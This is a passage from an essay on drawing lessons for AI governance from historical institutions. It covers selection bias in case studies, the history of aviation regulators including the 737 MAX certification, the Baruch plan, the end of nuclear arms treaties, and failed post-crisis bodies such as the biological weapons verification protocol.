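The probability that a body with inspection powers succeeds is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.2 in World A and 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.32 = 0.5 in World B. To tell which world this is, the researcher needs P(inspection), the share of all 100 bodies that can inspect, because the base rate of success, P(success), is 20 percent in both worlds. The researcher can estimate P(inspection) by studying a random sample of the failures. A sample of 20 would contain about 16 bodies with inspection powers in World A and about 4 in World B, which is usually enough to tell the worlds apart.

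Someone designing an agency also needs P(success | no inspection), because a 50 percent success rate among bodies with inspection powers is no reason to grant those powers if bodies without them do equally well. In *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), Sekhon showed that even a careful critic can omit this comparison, as Geddes did in another re-analysis, of Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military pressure helps cause social revolutions. That theory resembles the claim that a crisis will produce an institution, since in both a shock makes a large political change more likely.

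Skocpol had studied mainly France, Russia and China, which all had revolutions. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries whose social structure seemed to fit Skocpol's theory, and counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution within twenty years. Only Bolivia's was, while Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes concluded that the evidence cast doubt on the theory.

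Sekhon agreed that Skocpol had chosen cases badly, but he used Geddes's own table to compare how often revolution occurred with and without a defeat. Revolution followed one defeat in eight. He divided the years without a defeat into twenty-year blocks and found a revolution in about one block in eighteen or one in thirty-four, depending on which countries he included. Revolution was still unlikely after a defeat, but it was more likely than at other times. The seven defeats without a revolution show that defeat doesn't always bring revolution, but they are only weak evidence against the claim that it raises the odds.

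This is weak support for Skocpol, because the rate of one in eight rests on Bolivia alone. Collier and Mahoney add that Skocpol had limited the theory to states without a colonial past and had expressly excluded Bolivia and Mexico. But the arithmetic matters for both critics and users of AI precedents. A critic who lists crises that produced no institution would also need to know how often institutions appear without a crisis before concluding that crises are useless to reformers.

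### What successes alone can show

Some conclusions can be drawn from successes alone. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, defends studying successes as a test of necessary conditions. A feature is necessary for success if no body succeeds without it, so a researcher can test such a claim by collecting successes and looking for one that lacks the feature. A single clear example disproves the claim. In the table, four successful bodies have no inspection powers, so inspection is not necessary in either world, and the researcher could have learned this without looking at any failures.

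It is also possible to gather support for a necessary condition from successes, and Dion calculates how much. Suppose a researcher thinks at first that a feature is equally likely to be necessary or not. If it is not necessary, a share *a* of successful bodies would have it anyway. After *n* randomly chosen successes that all have the feature, the probability that it is necessary is

1 / (1 + *a*ⁿ)

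When *a* is one half, four cases bring the probability to 94 percent and a fifth takes it past 95, which is encouraging for people who can study only a few institutions. When *a* is 0.9, however, reaching 95 percent takes nearly thirty cases. Dion gives the example of a tax system as a necessary condition for revolution. Every revolution may well have happened in a country with taxes, but almost everything else happened in such countries too. Similarly, successful international agencies tend to have a budget, a secretariat and a founding text, so showing that any of these was essential would require a great many cases.

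The calculation also assumes that the researcher did not choose the successes for having the feature. Dion suspects that Skocpol chose France partly because it had a crisis of the state, since she came to it through a literature on European politics that emphasises such crises. Writers who look for agencies with inspectors because they want an AI inspectorate will find inspectors in every case, so their list can't test whether inspection is necessary.

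Other methodologists have challenged Dion's procedure. *Watching Your Posterior*, a reply to a 2002 article by Jason Seawright, describes Seawright's alternative test as a fundamental critique of Dion's procedure and several others. But the basic logic of disproof is secure, and it explains why critics and defenders can read Michael Porter's study of industrial competitiveness so differently. King and colleagues criticised the study because it covered ten nations that were already successful or improving. Dion replied that Porter had called certain national advantages "necessary" for success, and that successful nations are the right place to test such a claim. Collier and Mahoney pointed out that Porter had also examined failed industries within the ten countries.

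Proposals for AI can be sorted the same way. "No agency will work without inspectors" is a claim about necessity, which one successful agency without inspectors could refute. Testing the claim "Inspectors will make the agency work" requires looking for agencies that had inspectors and failed. Even if inspectors are necessary, knowing this may not help a designer much, because every failed agency might have had them too.

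Another defence is that a historian can follow events in detail inside one institution, a method political scientists call process tracing. The historian might find the letter in which a minister closes a plant because of an inspector's report, which is good evidence that inspection changed something on that occasion. Process tracing provides many observations from a single case and can rule out explanations that don't fit the sequence of events.

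Collier and Mahoney value this method but deny that it cures selection bias. Extreme successes often result from an unusual combination of advantages. A researcher who studies one closely will discover those advantages and may describe them correctly. The mistake is to assume that they matter just as much in ordinary cases. Suppose an agency prospered because of an exceptional first director and a rare thaw between rival powers. A detailed history would rightly emphasize both, but it could not show how much either usually contributes, or whether inspection would have worked without them.

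The two sides are closer on the broader value of studying successes than their language suggests. King and colleagues wrote that researchers can learn "nothing whatsoever" about causes from a study with no variation in the outcome unless they take other cases into account. Collier and Mahoney thought this too harsh. They argued that when people know little about a subject, close study of one or two examples may be more productive than a shallow comparison of many, because it shows what to measure and suggests explanations that nobody had considered. Geddes had already conceded much of this. She called such studies ideal for working out how events come about and for finding plausible causes, but denied that they could test the theories they suggested. For example, a chapter on CERN's voting rules can give designers an idea worth trying without showing how often such rules succeed.

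Successes alone are also enough to show that a body with inspection powers can work, and the 16 successful ones show this equally well in both worlds. They don't refute the objection that such a body probably won't work, because the same 16 successes occur whether four out of five inspecting bodies fail, as in World A, or half fail, as in World B.

### Studying only failures

Critics of success stories sometimes collect disasters instead, which repeats the error in reverse. In World A, 80 percent of the 80 failures had inspection powers. A critic who studied only those failures might conclude that inspection is useless or even harmful, perhaps because it provokes governments into resisting. Now suppose that all 20 successes had the powers as well. Bodies with them would succeed 20 times out of 84, or about 24 percent of the time, and bodies without them would never succeed. The study of failures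 would produce the same result, and the critic would be advising designers to drop a feature that every successful body had.

Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal made this criticism of research on deterrence, the use of threats to stop an opponent from acting. They complained that case studies concentrated on serious international crises. By the time there is a crisis, deterrence has usually failed at some earlier stage. When it works well, the opponent never acts, and there may be no event for a historian to study. Collections of crises therefore leave out many successes and cannot show how often deterrence works.

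One study that drew this criticism, by Richard Lebow, examined thirteen crises in which one side tested another's commitment. Deterrence theory named four conditions for success, including defining a commitment clearly and communicating it. In eight of the crises, deterrence failed even though the defending side had met all four. Lebow took this as evidence against the theory. Dion argues that it shows only that the four conditions do not guarantee success. The theory had called them necessary, so it would predict the failures in the other five crises, where at least one condition was missing.

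A collection of failures is therefore useful too, because it can disprove a claim that something always works. One failed agency with inspection powers, for example, is enough to refute the claim that such agencies are bound to work. Researchers can also compare failures with one another. Alexander George and Richard Smoke did this in the study of American deterrence that Achen and Snidal criticised. They wanted to explain why deterrence failed in different ways, from a cautious probe to a sudden seizure that left the defender no time to respond. Collier and Mahoney thought the book was well designed to answer that question, but not to test deterrence theory in general.

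### Success compared with what?

Each of the 100 invented bodies was already labelled a success or a failure. Labelling a real institution requires judging what would have happened if it had never existed. Accidents may fall under one regulator because engineers built better machines, and may rise under another even though it prevented many more. Someone who labels the first regulator a success and the second a failure will be comparing misclassified cases.

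Institutions that exist to prevent a catastrophe are especially hard to judge. King and colleagues give nuclear war as an extreme example. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so the outcome has not varied since then. When their book appeared in 1994, many scholars credited this to the existence of at least two nuclear superpowers, which they regarded as constant over the same period. Because neither the outcome nor the supposed cause changed, the record alone cannot show whether one produced the other. Anyone who credits the absence of nuclear war to a treaty or agency that has been in place for most of that time faces the same problem.

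The verdict can also depend on its timing. Geddes discusses the economist Albert Hirschman, whose study of inflation in Chile ended in 1961. Prices had risen by 33 percent in 1959, but by only 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that rival groups might eventually learn that their contest over incomes was futile. Inflation soon returned to higher levels. Collier and Mahoney note in Hirschman's defence that he had allowed for the opposite possibility, in a sentence that Geddes left out of her quotation. Even so, later events can undermine an early verdict, as the American withdrawal from the IPCC did to the surveys of 2023.

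A comparison of success rates can mislead even when every label is correct. In World B, half of the bodies with inspection powers succeed, against 6 percent of the others. But governments don't grant inspection powers at random. Suppose that in 30 of the 100 cases the governments sincerely wanted the body to work, and that they gave inspection powers to 24 of those bodies. Sixteen of the 24 succeeded, as did four of the six without the powers, so two thirds succeeded in each group. In the other 70 cases the governments were unwilling, and every body failed, both the eight that could inspect and the 62 that could not. These figures exactly match World B's totals, yet inspection powers made no difference to whether a body succeeded. Bodies with the powers succeeded more often overall only because governments that wanted a body to work were more likely to grant them.

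Sekhon raises the same problem about revolutions. Weak states may be more likely both to suffer a foreign attack and to have a revolution. If so, the attack need not have caused the revolution. In an experiment, random assignment would address this by tending to make the two groups alike in every other respect. No one can randomly assign treaties or agencies to problems, so researchers have to look for cases to compare that were similar to begin with.

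King and colleagues sketch a study of arms control that avoids selecting cases by their outcome. A researcher could choose types of weapon that the United States and the Soviet Union possessed during the Cold War, some covered by a treaty and some not, and only then compare how fast the two countries went on acquiring each type. The weapons outside the treaties would give some idea of how fast the countries might have acquired the others without a treaty. But that idea would be wrong if the two governments had mostly signed treaties about weapons they no longer wanted.

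## The full records of aviation safety and nuclear arms control

Writers on AI usually begin an institution's history when it started to work, which means 1944 for ICAO, 1957 for the IAEA and 1958 for the FAA. All three followed earlier bodies or plans that lost their powers, attracted too few members or never got started. Writers also often omit the later part of the nuclear record, when treaties that had worked for years ended.

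### The air agencies before ICAO

The peace conference after the First World War produced the first international air agency. The Paris Convention of 1919 recognised each state's control of its airspace and created a commission, which began work in 1922, to maintain common rules on matters such as registering aircraft and licensing pilots. The convention never covered enough of the world. The United States signed but did not ratify it, and Germany and the Soviet Union stayed out. Spain, Portugal and a group of Latin American governments wrote a rival convention in Madrid in 1926, but few of them ratified it. The United States joined a third convention, signed in Havana in 1928, which had no permanent body to keep its technical rules up to date.

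Some governments wanted far more than common rules, because they feared bombers and knew how easily an air force could convert airliners into them. At the World Disarmament Conference in 1932, France proposed putting heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations and placing civil aviation under international control. The conference broke up without a treaty. At the Chicago conference of 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed a world authority that would own and run the airlines on the main international routes. The other delegations rejected the idea and also failed to agree on who should allocate routes and set fares. They did agree on technical standards, and created ICAO to write them.

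ICAO replaced the Paris commission in 1947, but the Soviet Union did not join until 1970. ICAO shows that governments will accept common technical standards from an international body. But a designer who studies only ICAO would miss that governments needed two attempts to get nearly every country into one organisation, and that they refused every version with real power over airlines or air forces.

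### Four American regulators in thirty-two years

Congress first regulated flying in 1926, when the Air Commerce Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, mark out airways and investigate accidents. The department kept its findings on individual crashes to itself until 1931, when newspapers demanded to know the cause of an airliner crash in Kansas that killed the football coach Knute Rockne. In 1935 a crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The department's air bureau investigated and blamed the airline, but a Senate committee blamed the bureau, which ran the navigation aids along the route and so may have helped cause the accident it investigated.

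A 1938 act moved regulation to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority and gave accident investigation to a separate three-member Air Safety Board. The board lasted less than two years. President Roosevelt abolished it in June 1940, when domestic US airlines had gone more than a year without a fatal accident. He gave its work to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also wrote the safety rules. The period without fatal accidents ended that August, when a crash in Virginia killed another senator.

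The first attempt at independent investigation did not survive, and a specialised investigator returned only in 1967, with the National Transportation Safety Board, which remained attached to the Department of Transportation until 1975. People now treat independent investigation as one of aviation's great strengths, and American officials applied the idea to computer security when they set up the Cyber Safety Review Board.

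Congress created the FAA after three midair collisions, though the usual account links it to only one. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to spot and avoid each other. Congress responded in 1957 with a temporary board to modernise air traffic control. Airliners then collided with military jets in April and again in May 1958, killing 61 people in total. A senator introduced a bill for a new agency the day after the May collision, and the Federal Aviation Act became law in August. The Act gave the new agency sole control of the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. Even so, two airliners collided over New York City in December 1960, killing 134 people.

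The Grand Canyon collision helped bring about the FAA, so it is fair evidence that a crisis can lead to reform. But the reform came two years later, after further deaths, and it built on three earlier regulators. Congress already had inspectors, licensing rules and thirty years of experience to give the new agency, whereas nobody has anything comparable for advanced AI.

### How safe flying became

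Aviation's safety record is as good as its admirers believe. Boeing's data, cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, show more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures of commercial jets in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, or about 0.18 per million. IATA also includes propeller-driven turboprops, so the two series aren't exactly comparable, but they imply that the fatal accident rate fell roughly two hundredfold. At the 1959 rate, the nearly 40 million flights that airlines now operate each year would result in about 1,400 fatal accidents, compared with the eight that occurred in 2025.

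It is harder to say how much of this the regulators achieved. The figures are worldwide, but the FAA regulates only one country. The 1959 rate is also based on a small number of flights, by crews who were new to jets, so some of the steep early fall would probably have happened even without regulation, as crews gained experience and engines improved.

Flying also had an advantage over other dangerous technologies, because its accidents were common enough to learn from and almost impossible to hide. They still provide lessons, because most of them no longer kill anyone. IATA counted 51 accidents in 2025, 43 of them nonfatal.

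Investigators could also usually find the cause of a crash. After two Comet jets broke up in the air in early 1954, British engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure to simulate flights until the metal cracked from fatigue. Aircraft designers everywhere then knew what to change. Airlines also needed the public's trust. A crash on one airline frightened other airlines' customers, so each airline had a commercial reason to want rules that bound its competitors.

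Without these conditions, the same institutions might have achieved much less. Nuclear arms control, for example, has no frequent, small nuclear wars to investigate and learn from. An AI regulator would be somewhere between aviation safety and nuclear arms control. Everyday failures of AI systems are frequent and many are visible, so investigating them could steadily reduce them. But a first catastrophe from loss of control might happen without any smaller accidents to learn from beforehand.

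### The 737 MAX

In August 2018 the FAA published a fact sheet reporting that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 percent in twenty years. Two months later a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the model as safe only in March 2017.

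Faulty sensor readings and software were critical factors in both crashes. Boeing had given the 737 larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions, and compensated with a program called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air, although the aircraft carried two. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots lost control.

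*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how such a design passed inspection. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of a new aircraft on its behalf, which should free its own engineers for novel and safety-critical designs. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

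Delegation on this scale works only if the authorised employees tell the FAA what they know. The committee found several occasions when they apparently did not:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Four authorised employees knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
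- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and more pilot training. An authorised employee agreed to the plan.
- In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and about false sensor readings, the combination that later brought down both aircraft. The employee did not inform the FAA.

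Fear may explain some of this silence. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39 percent of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

FAA staff were also poorly informed. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's tail surfaces farther at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA if it could remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

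The committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, which occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. That is the judgement of one party's staff, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found many of the same weaknesses. It found that FAA officials did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that nothing in the delegation scheme ensured that Boeing's authorised staff were independent enough. The OIG also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This is a bigger problem for anyone planning to copy the FAA than a broken rule would be, because a faithful copy would include the process that failed.

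Delegation has serious defenders. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that an official panel of outside specialists wanted changes to the process but judged it effective and opposed dismantling it. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* page says delegation has been part of the system since the 1920s and argues that American aviation would have struggled to grow without it. The long fall in accidents also happened under delegation. The case against the 737 MAX's certification is therefore mainly about how much the FAA delegated, and whether it kept the new and dangerous parts for itself.

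Reform has been slow since then. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing improperly influenced a simulator test of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, according to a Senate Commerce Committee staff report. In 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly over claims that the company had pressured its authorised staff in 2023 and 2024. ArcaMax reports that one of them was pressed to sign off on a 737 MAX.

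The FAA (2026) decided in July to let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after eight months in which Boeing's findings on production quality matched the agency's. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate and are separate from design approval. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rule for adding new technology to old models.

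The House committee also thought that the good safety record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Someone who judged the FAA in August 2018 would have seen excellent figures and had no way of knowing that a dangerous aircraft was already in service. Amodei's version of the FAA for AI would depend on outside testing. An agency with too few engineers would be under constant pressure to let the developers' own staff do that testing, and the 737 MAX shows that this can allow a dangerous product into service.

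### The plan to put the atom under the United Nations

The best-known failure in nuclear history, the attempt to establish international control, began before Hiroshima. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven influential plans from 1944 to 1946. The first, Niels Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt in July 1944, did not explain how international control would work. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, suggested introducing it in stages. Countries would first share scientific information, then admit inspectors, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. A month later Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

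The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after the two officials in charge, was based on the view that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and any other facility that could help to make a bomb. Countries could still run power plants on "denatured" fuel from the authority, which scientists then wrongly believed could be made unusable in weapons. The authority would spread its own plants across many countries so that, if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would gain a decisive lead.

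President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present an American plan. Baruch was a financier who was popular with Congress and knew little about the subject. He did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and changed it. His version kept private companies in mining and refining, promised swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the great powers' UN Security Council veto on atomic matters. It began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

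Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs to destroy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone took as a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

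### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One that would have troubled any plan was that control had to come in stages, and every order of stages favoured someone. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared Baruch's version to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing.

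The other problem was inspection. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have needed to travel widely enough in the Soviet Union to find a hidden bomb programme. They would also have found targets for an attack, and Stalin refused to allow any foreign inspectors into the country.

Neither country's leaders wanted an agreement enough to overcome this. Many American officials thought the bomb was the only thing that could protect Europe from the much larger Soviet army. They also expected their monopoly to last, partly because they believed the Soviet Union had too little good uranium. By August 1945, Stalin had committed the Soviet Union to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

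Baruch's fight over the veto made agreement harder to reach and gained almost nothing. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others could have responded, even with war, whatever the voting rules. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think agreement would have required a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. Even then, the scheme might soon have broken down.

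They also warn against relying on this outcome. They write that the episode is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock to the decisions could have changed how it ended. They advise readers to give more weight to how leaders formed beliefs and responded to information than to the failure itself. This warning is in slight tension with the claim that failure was overdetermined, but the two are compatible if only a very large shock could have prevented it. Most of the evidence is also from the American side, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

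Other writers have been less cautious. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the failure as proof that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial measures, though its author is unsure which lessons matter most. Later events lend some support to the second reading, since the UN dissolved the commission in 1952 and governments created the far weaker IAEA five years later. But by then Stalin was dead and the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly, so the comparison can't show that the earlier plan failed because it was too bold.

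Zaidi and Dafoe think the next best analogy may be the campaign for international control of aviation between 1920 and 1945. Much as in the first case, governments rejected the ambitious plans and then accepted a technical agency. Two cases are very few, but in both, the institution that people now cite as a model is the survivor of several attempts and is weaker than its early advocates wanted. Röhrlich adds that several leading figures of the early nuclear age did not expect to stop the spread of the bomb at all.

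### The treaties that ended

The superpowers' later agreements covered much less than Baruch had proposed. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences so that neither side could strike first and then block the other's retaliation. They also agreed a five-year freeze on missile launchers. *The Baruch Plan*, a study published soon afterwards by the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, expressed the hope in its foreword that the reasons for the plan's failure would help negotiators prepare for the next round, SALT II. The two countries signed a SALT II treaty in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it.

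By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, as the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required, and each side's inspectors had watched the other's work. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

START II never took effect. The American and Russian presidents signed it in January 1993, agreeing to cut each side's long-range warheads to at most 3,500 and to ban land-based missiles that carried several warheads. Countries are tempted to use such missiles early, because each one can destroy several enemy missiles but can also lose all its warheads in a single enemy strike. The US Senate approved the treaty in 1996, and the Russian parliament approved it in 2000 with conditions designed to preserve the ABM Treaty.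 The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 to build missile defences, and Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied. American officials wanted a new treaty that would cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refused to take part. Russia's foreign minister said in February that his country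 would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did.

From 1977 to 1994, no binding agreement limited the total number of American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range missiles and bombers. The freeze of 1972 had run out, SALT II never took effect, and the first START treaty was not yet in force. The ABM Treaty still restricted defences, and for much of the time the two governments chose to observe the lapsed or unratified limits. The familiar account of five unbroken decades of arms control omits this seventeen-year gap. *After New START* (2026), for example, describes the treaty's expiry as the first time since the early 1970s that the two countries have had no legally binding limits on their strategic forces.

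A survey of these four treaties would have reached very different conclusions depending on its date:

| Treaty | 1996 | 2006 | 2016 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM (signed 1972) | In force | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| INF (signed 1987) | In force | In force | In force | Ended |
| START II (signed 1993) | Awaiting Russian approval | Abandoned | Abandoned | Abandoned |
| New START (signed 2010) | – | – | In force | Expired |

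In 1996, nuclear arms control looked like a growing system, with two treaties in force and a third expected. None of them is in force today, so any judgment that arms control succeeded needs to specify the date it applies to.

A treaty can succeed even if it later ends. The missiles eliminated under the INF treaty stayed destroyed, and New START ran for the longest term its text allowed. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, well past the ten years that the working definition requires of a lasting reform. New START is a borderline case, since its limits still held on its tenth anniversary but inspections had already stopped. These records are good evidence that rivals can restrain themselves for a generation, but not that a permanent ban on some dangerous kind of AI would hold. Either side could leave the ABM or INF treaty with six months' notice, and the United States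 eventually left both.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

Limiting the number of nuclear states has been a more durable success. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might be able to build nuclear weapons by 1964. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a set of extracts for students of AI safety, puts the number of nuclear-armed countries at nine in 2023. Only three of them acquired the bomb after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. South Africa dismantled the weapons it had built, and three former Soviet republics gave up the ones they had inherited.

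Specialists disagree about how much of this the treaty and its inspectors achieved. In one of BlueDot's extracts, Rosenthal and Stern credit a mixture of methods, including IAEA inspections, export controls, sanctions and alliances, and suspect that the explanation varies by country. Japan and many European countries had less need of their own bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. Other governments sometimes used force or the threat of it. The UN had Iraq's programme dismantled after the Gulf War of 1991, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

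Paul Scharre gives treaties a smaller role. He thinks countries hold back from using a weapon when they fear that an opponent will retaliate in kind. Germany did not use poison gas on the battlefield against enemies who could respond with it, yet it killed millions in gas chambers. Japan used gas against China, which had none. In his view, treaties mainly help by setting a clear line, such as "no gas", that each side can expect the other to recognise.

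Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy warned, but his warning was a forecast, so the difference doesn't show what would have happened without the treaty. Membership is also weak evidence that the treaty worked. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb. This pattern would appear if the treaty restrained its members, but also if the countries that wanted a bomb simply stayed out or left.

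The end of New START is a partial test of the same question. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiating team, argues that the treaty's binding limits held back any Russian build-up. The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* quotes her and notes that Washington never accused Russia of exceeding the limits, even after inspections stopped. Scharre's explanation will look stronger if both countries stay near 1,550 warheads for years without a treaty, and Gottemoeller's will if they build quickly. China complicates the test, because its growing arsenal gives the United States a reason to build more whatever Russia does.

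## Post-crisis institutions that failed, and how common failure is

Governments tried several times to control aviation and nuclear weapons, and some of those attempts left working institutions behind. Equally earnest efforts after other crises left very little. Sometimes governments never complete the institution. Sometimes they open it but then let it go dormant, abolish it, or run it for decades without getting the effect they wanted. Someone designing a body for AI would guard against each of these failures differently, since a plan that cannot win agreement has a different problem from an agency that opens without money.

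Researchers have measured how common some of these failures are, but they used different tests and studied different populations: trade organisations, international organisations in general, and treaties. Their figures are not limited to organisations and treaties that followed a crisis.

### Never completed: inspectors for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

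The consequences of this gap became clear slowly. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme after joining the convention. In 1995 Iraq admitted to UN inspectors that it too had made biological weapons.

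The convention's members had already asked experts to study verification, and in 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol. By March 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. Staff of a new international organisation would visit some of the declared sites, and could investigate on site if one member accused another of a breach.

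On 25 July 2001 the United States told the group that it could not accept the text and saw no way to fix it. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Other delegations were unwilling to continue without the Americans, and the talks stopped. That autumn, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The US government did not reconsider, and in December it proposed ending the group's mandate. The members then suspended their conference for a year.

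This case is hard to reconcile with the belief that a crisis will force countries to create an institution. The United States, whose consent was missing, suffered a biological attack a few months after negotiators received a complete draft, but the attack did not change the outcome. It may even have strengthened the American wish to protect defensive research from foreign visitors.

The American objections were partly technical. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also make a weapon, and someone can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so an inspector who finds nothing has learned little. The United States also had the largest biotechnology industry, and so the most secrets to lose. The objections were political too, because the Bush administration, which took office in 2001, distrusted arms control treaties in general. Other governments had spent years trying to narrow the inspections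 or loosen export controls, so the protocol might have failed even with American support.

The members later settled for regular meetings and, from 2006, a support unit with a staff of three. In 2022 they set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda, 21 years after abandoning the draft.

There is no agreed rate for failures of this kind, partly because it is unclear what to count. Treaties that governments signed but never brought into force would be the easiest to count, because signatures and ratifications are public record. In 1948, for example, 53 countries signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, which never opened because the US Congress would not approve the charter. But a count of signed treaties would leave out the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy and the biological weapons protocol, which nobody signed. Counting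 abandoned drafts would include the protocol, and counting every serious proposal would make the total almost unlimited. The rate also depends on how long the researcher waits, since a treaty that seems to have failed after four years may come into force in the fifth.

### Dormant: a relief union with almost no money

The International Relief Union was one of these late arrivals. On 28 December 1908 an earthquake destroyed the Italian cities of Messina and Reggio Calabria and killed between 80,000 and 120,000 people. Many countries sent aid, and much of it arrived in confusion. Schemper (2019), in *Writing the History of “Natural” Disasters*, notes that no international organisation existed to coordinate the relief, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross declined to do so because it considered peacetime disasters outside its mandate. After the First World War Giovanni Ciraolo,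 an Italian senator from Messina, proposed an organisation of governments to manage disaster relief and prevention. His supporters often cited the chaos of 1908.

*Connected by Calamity* (Irwin, 2017) dates the proposal to 1921 and the Union's founding to 1927. The Union began work only in 1932, 24 years after the earthquake, once enough governments had ratified its convention.

Members paid into an initial fund in shares of 700 Swiss francs, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that each country's quota would be based on its contribution to the League of Nations. New Zealand's Evening Post (1935) reported that the Union depended on voluntary grants, private contributions and bequests for any further money.

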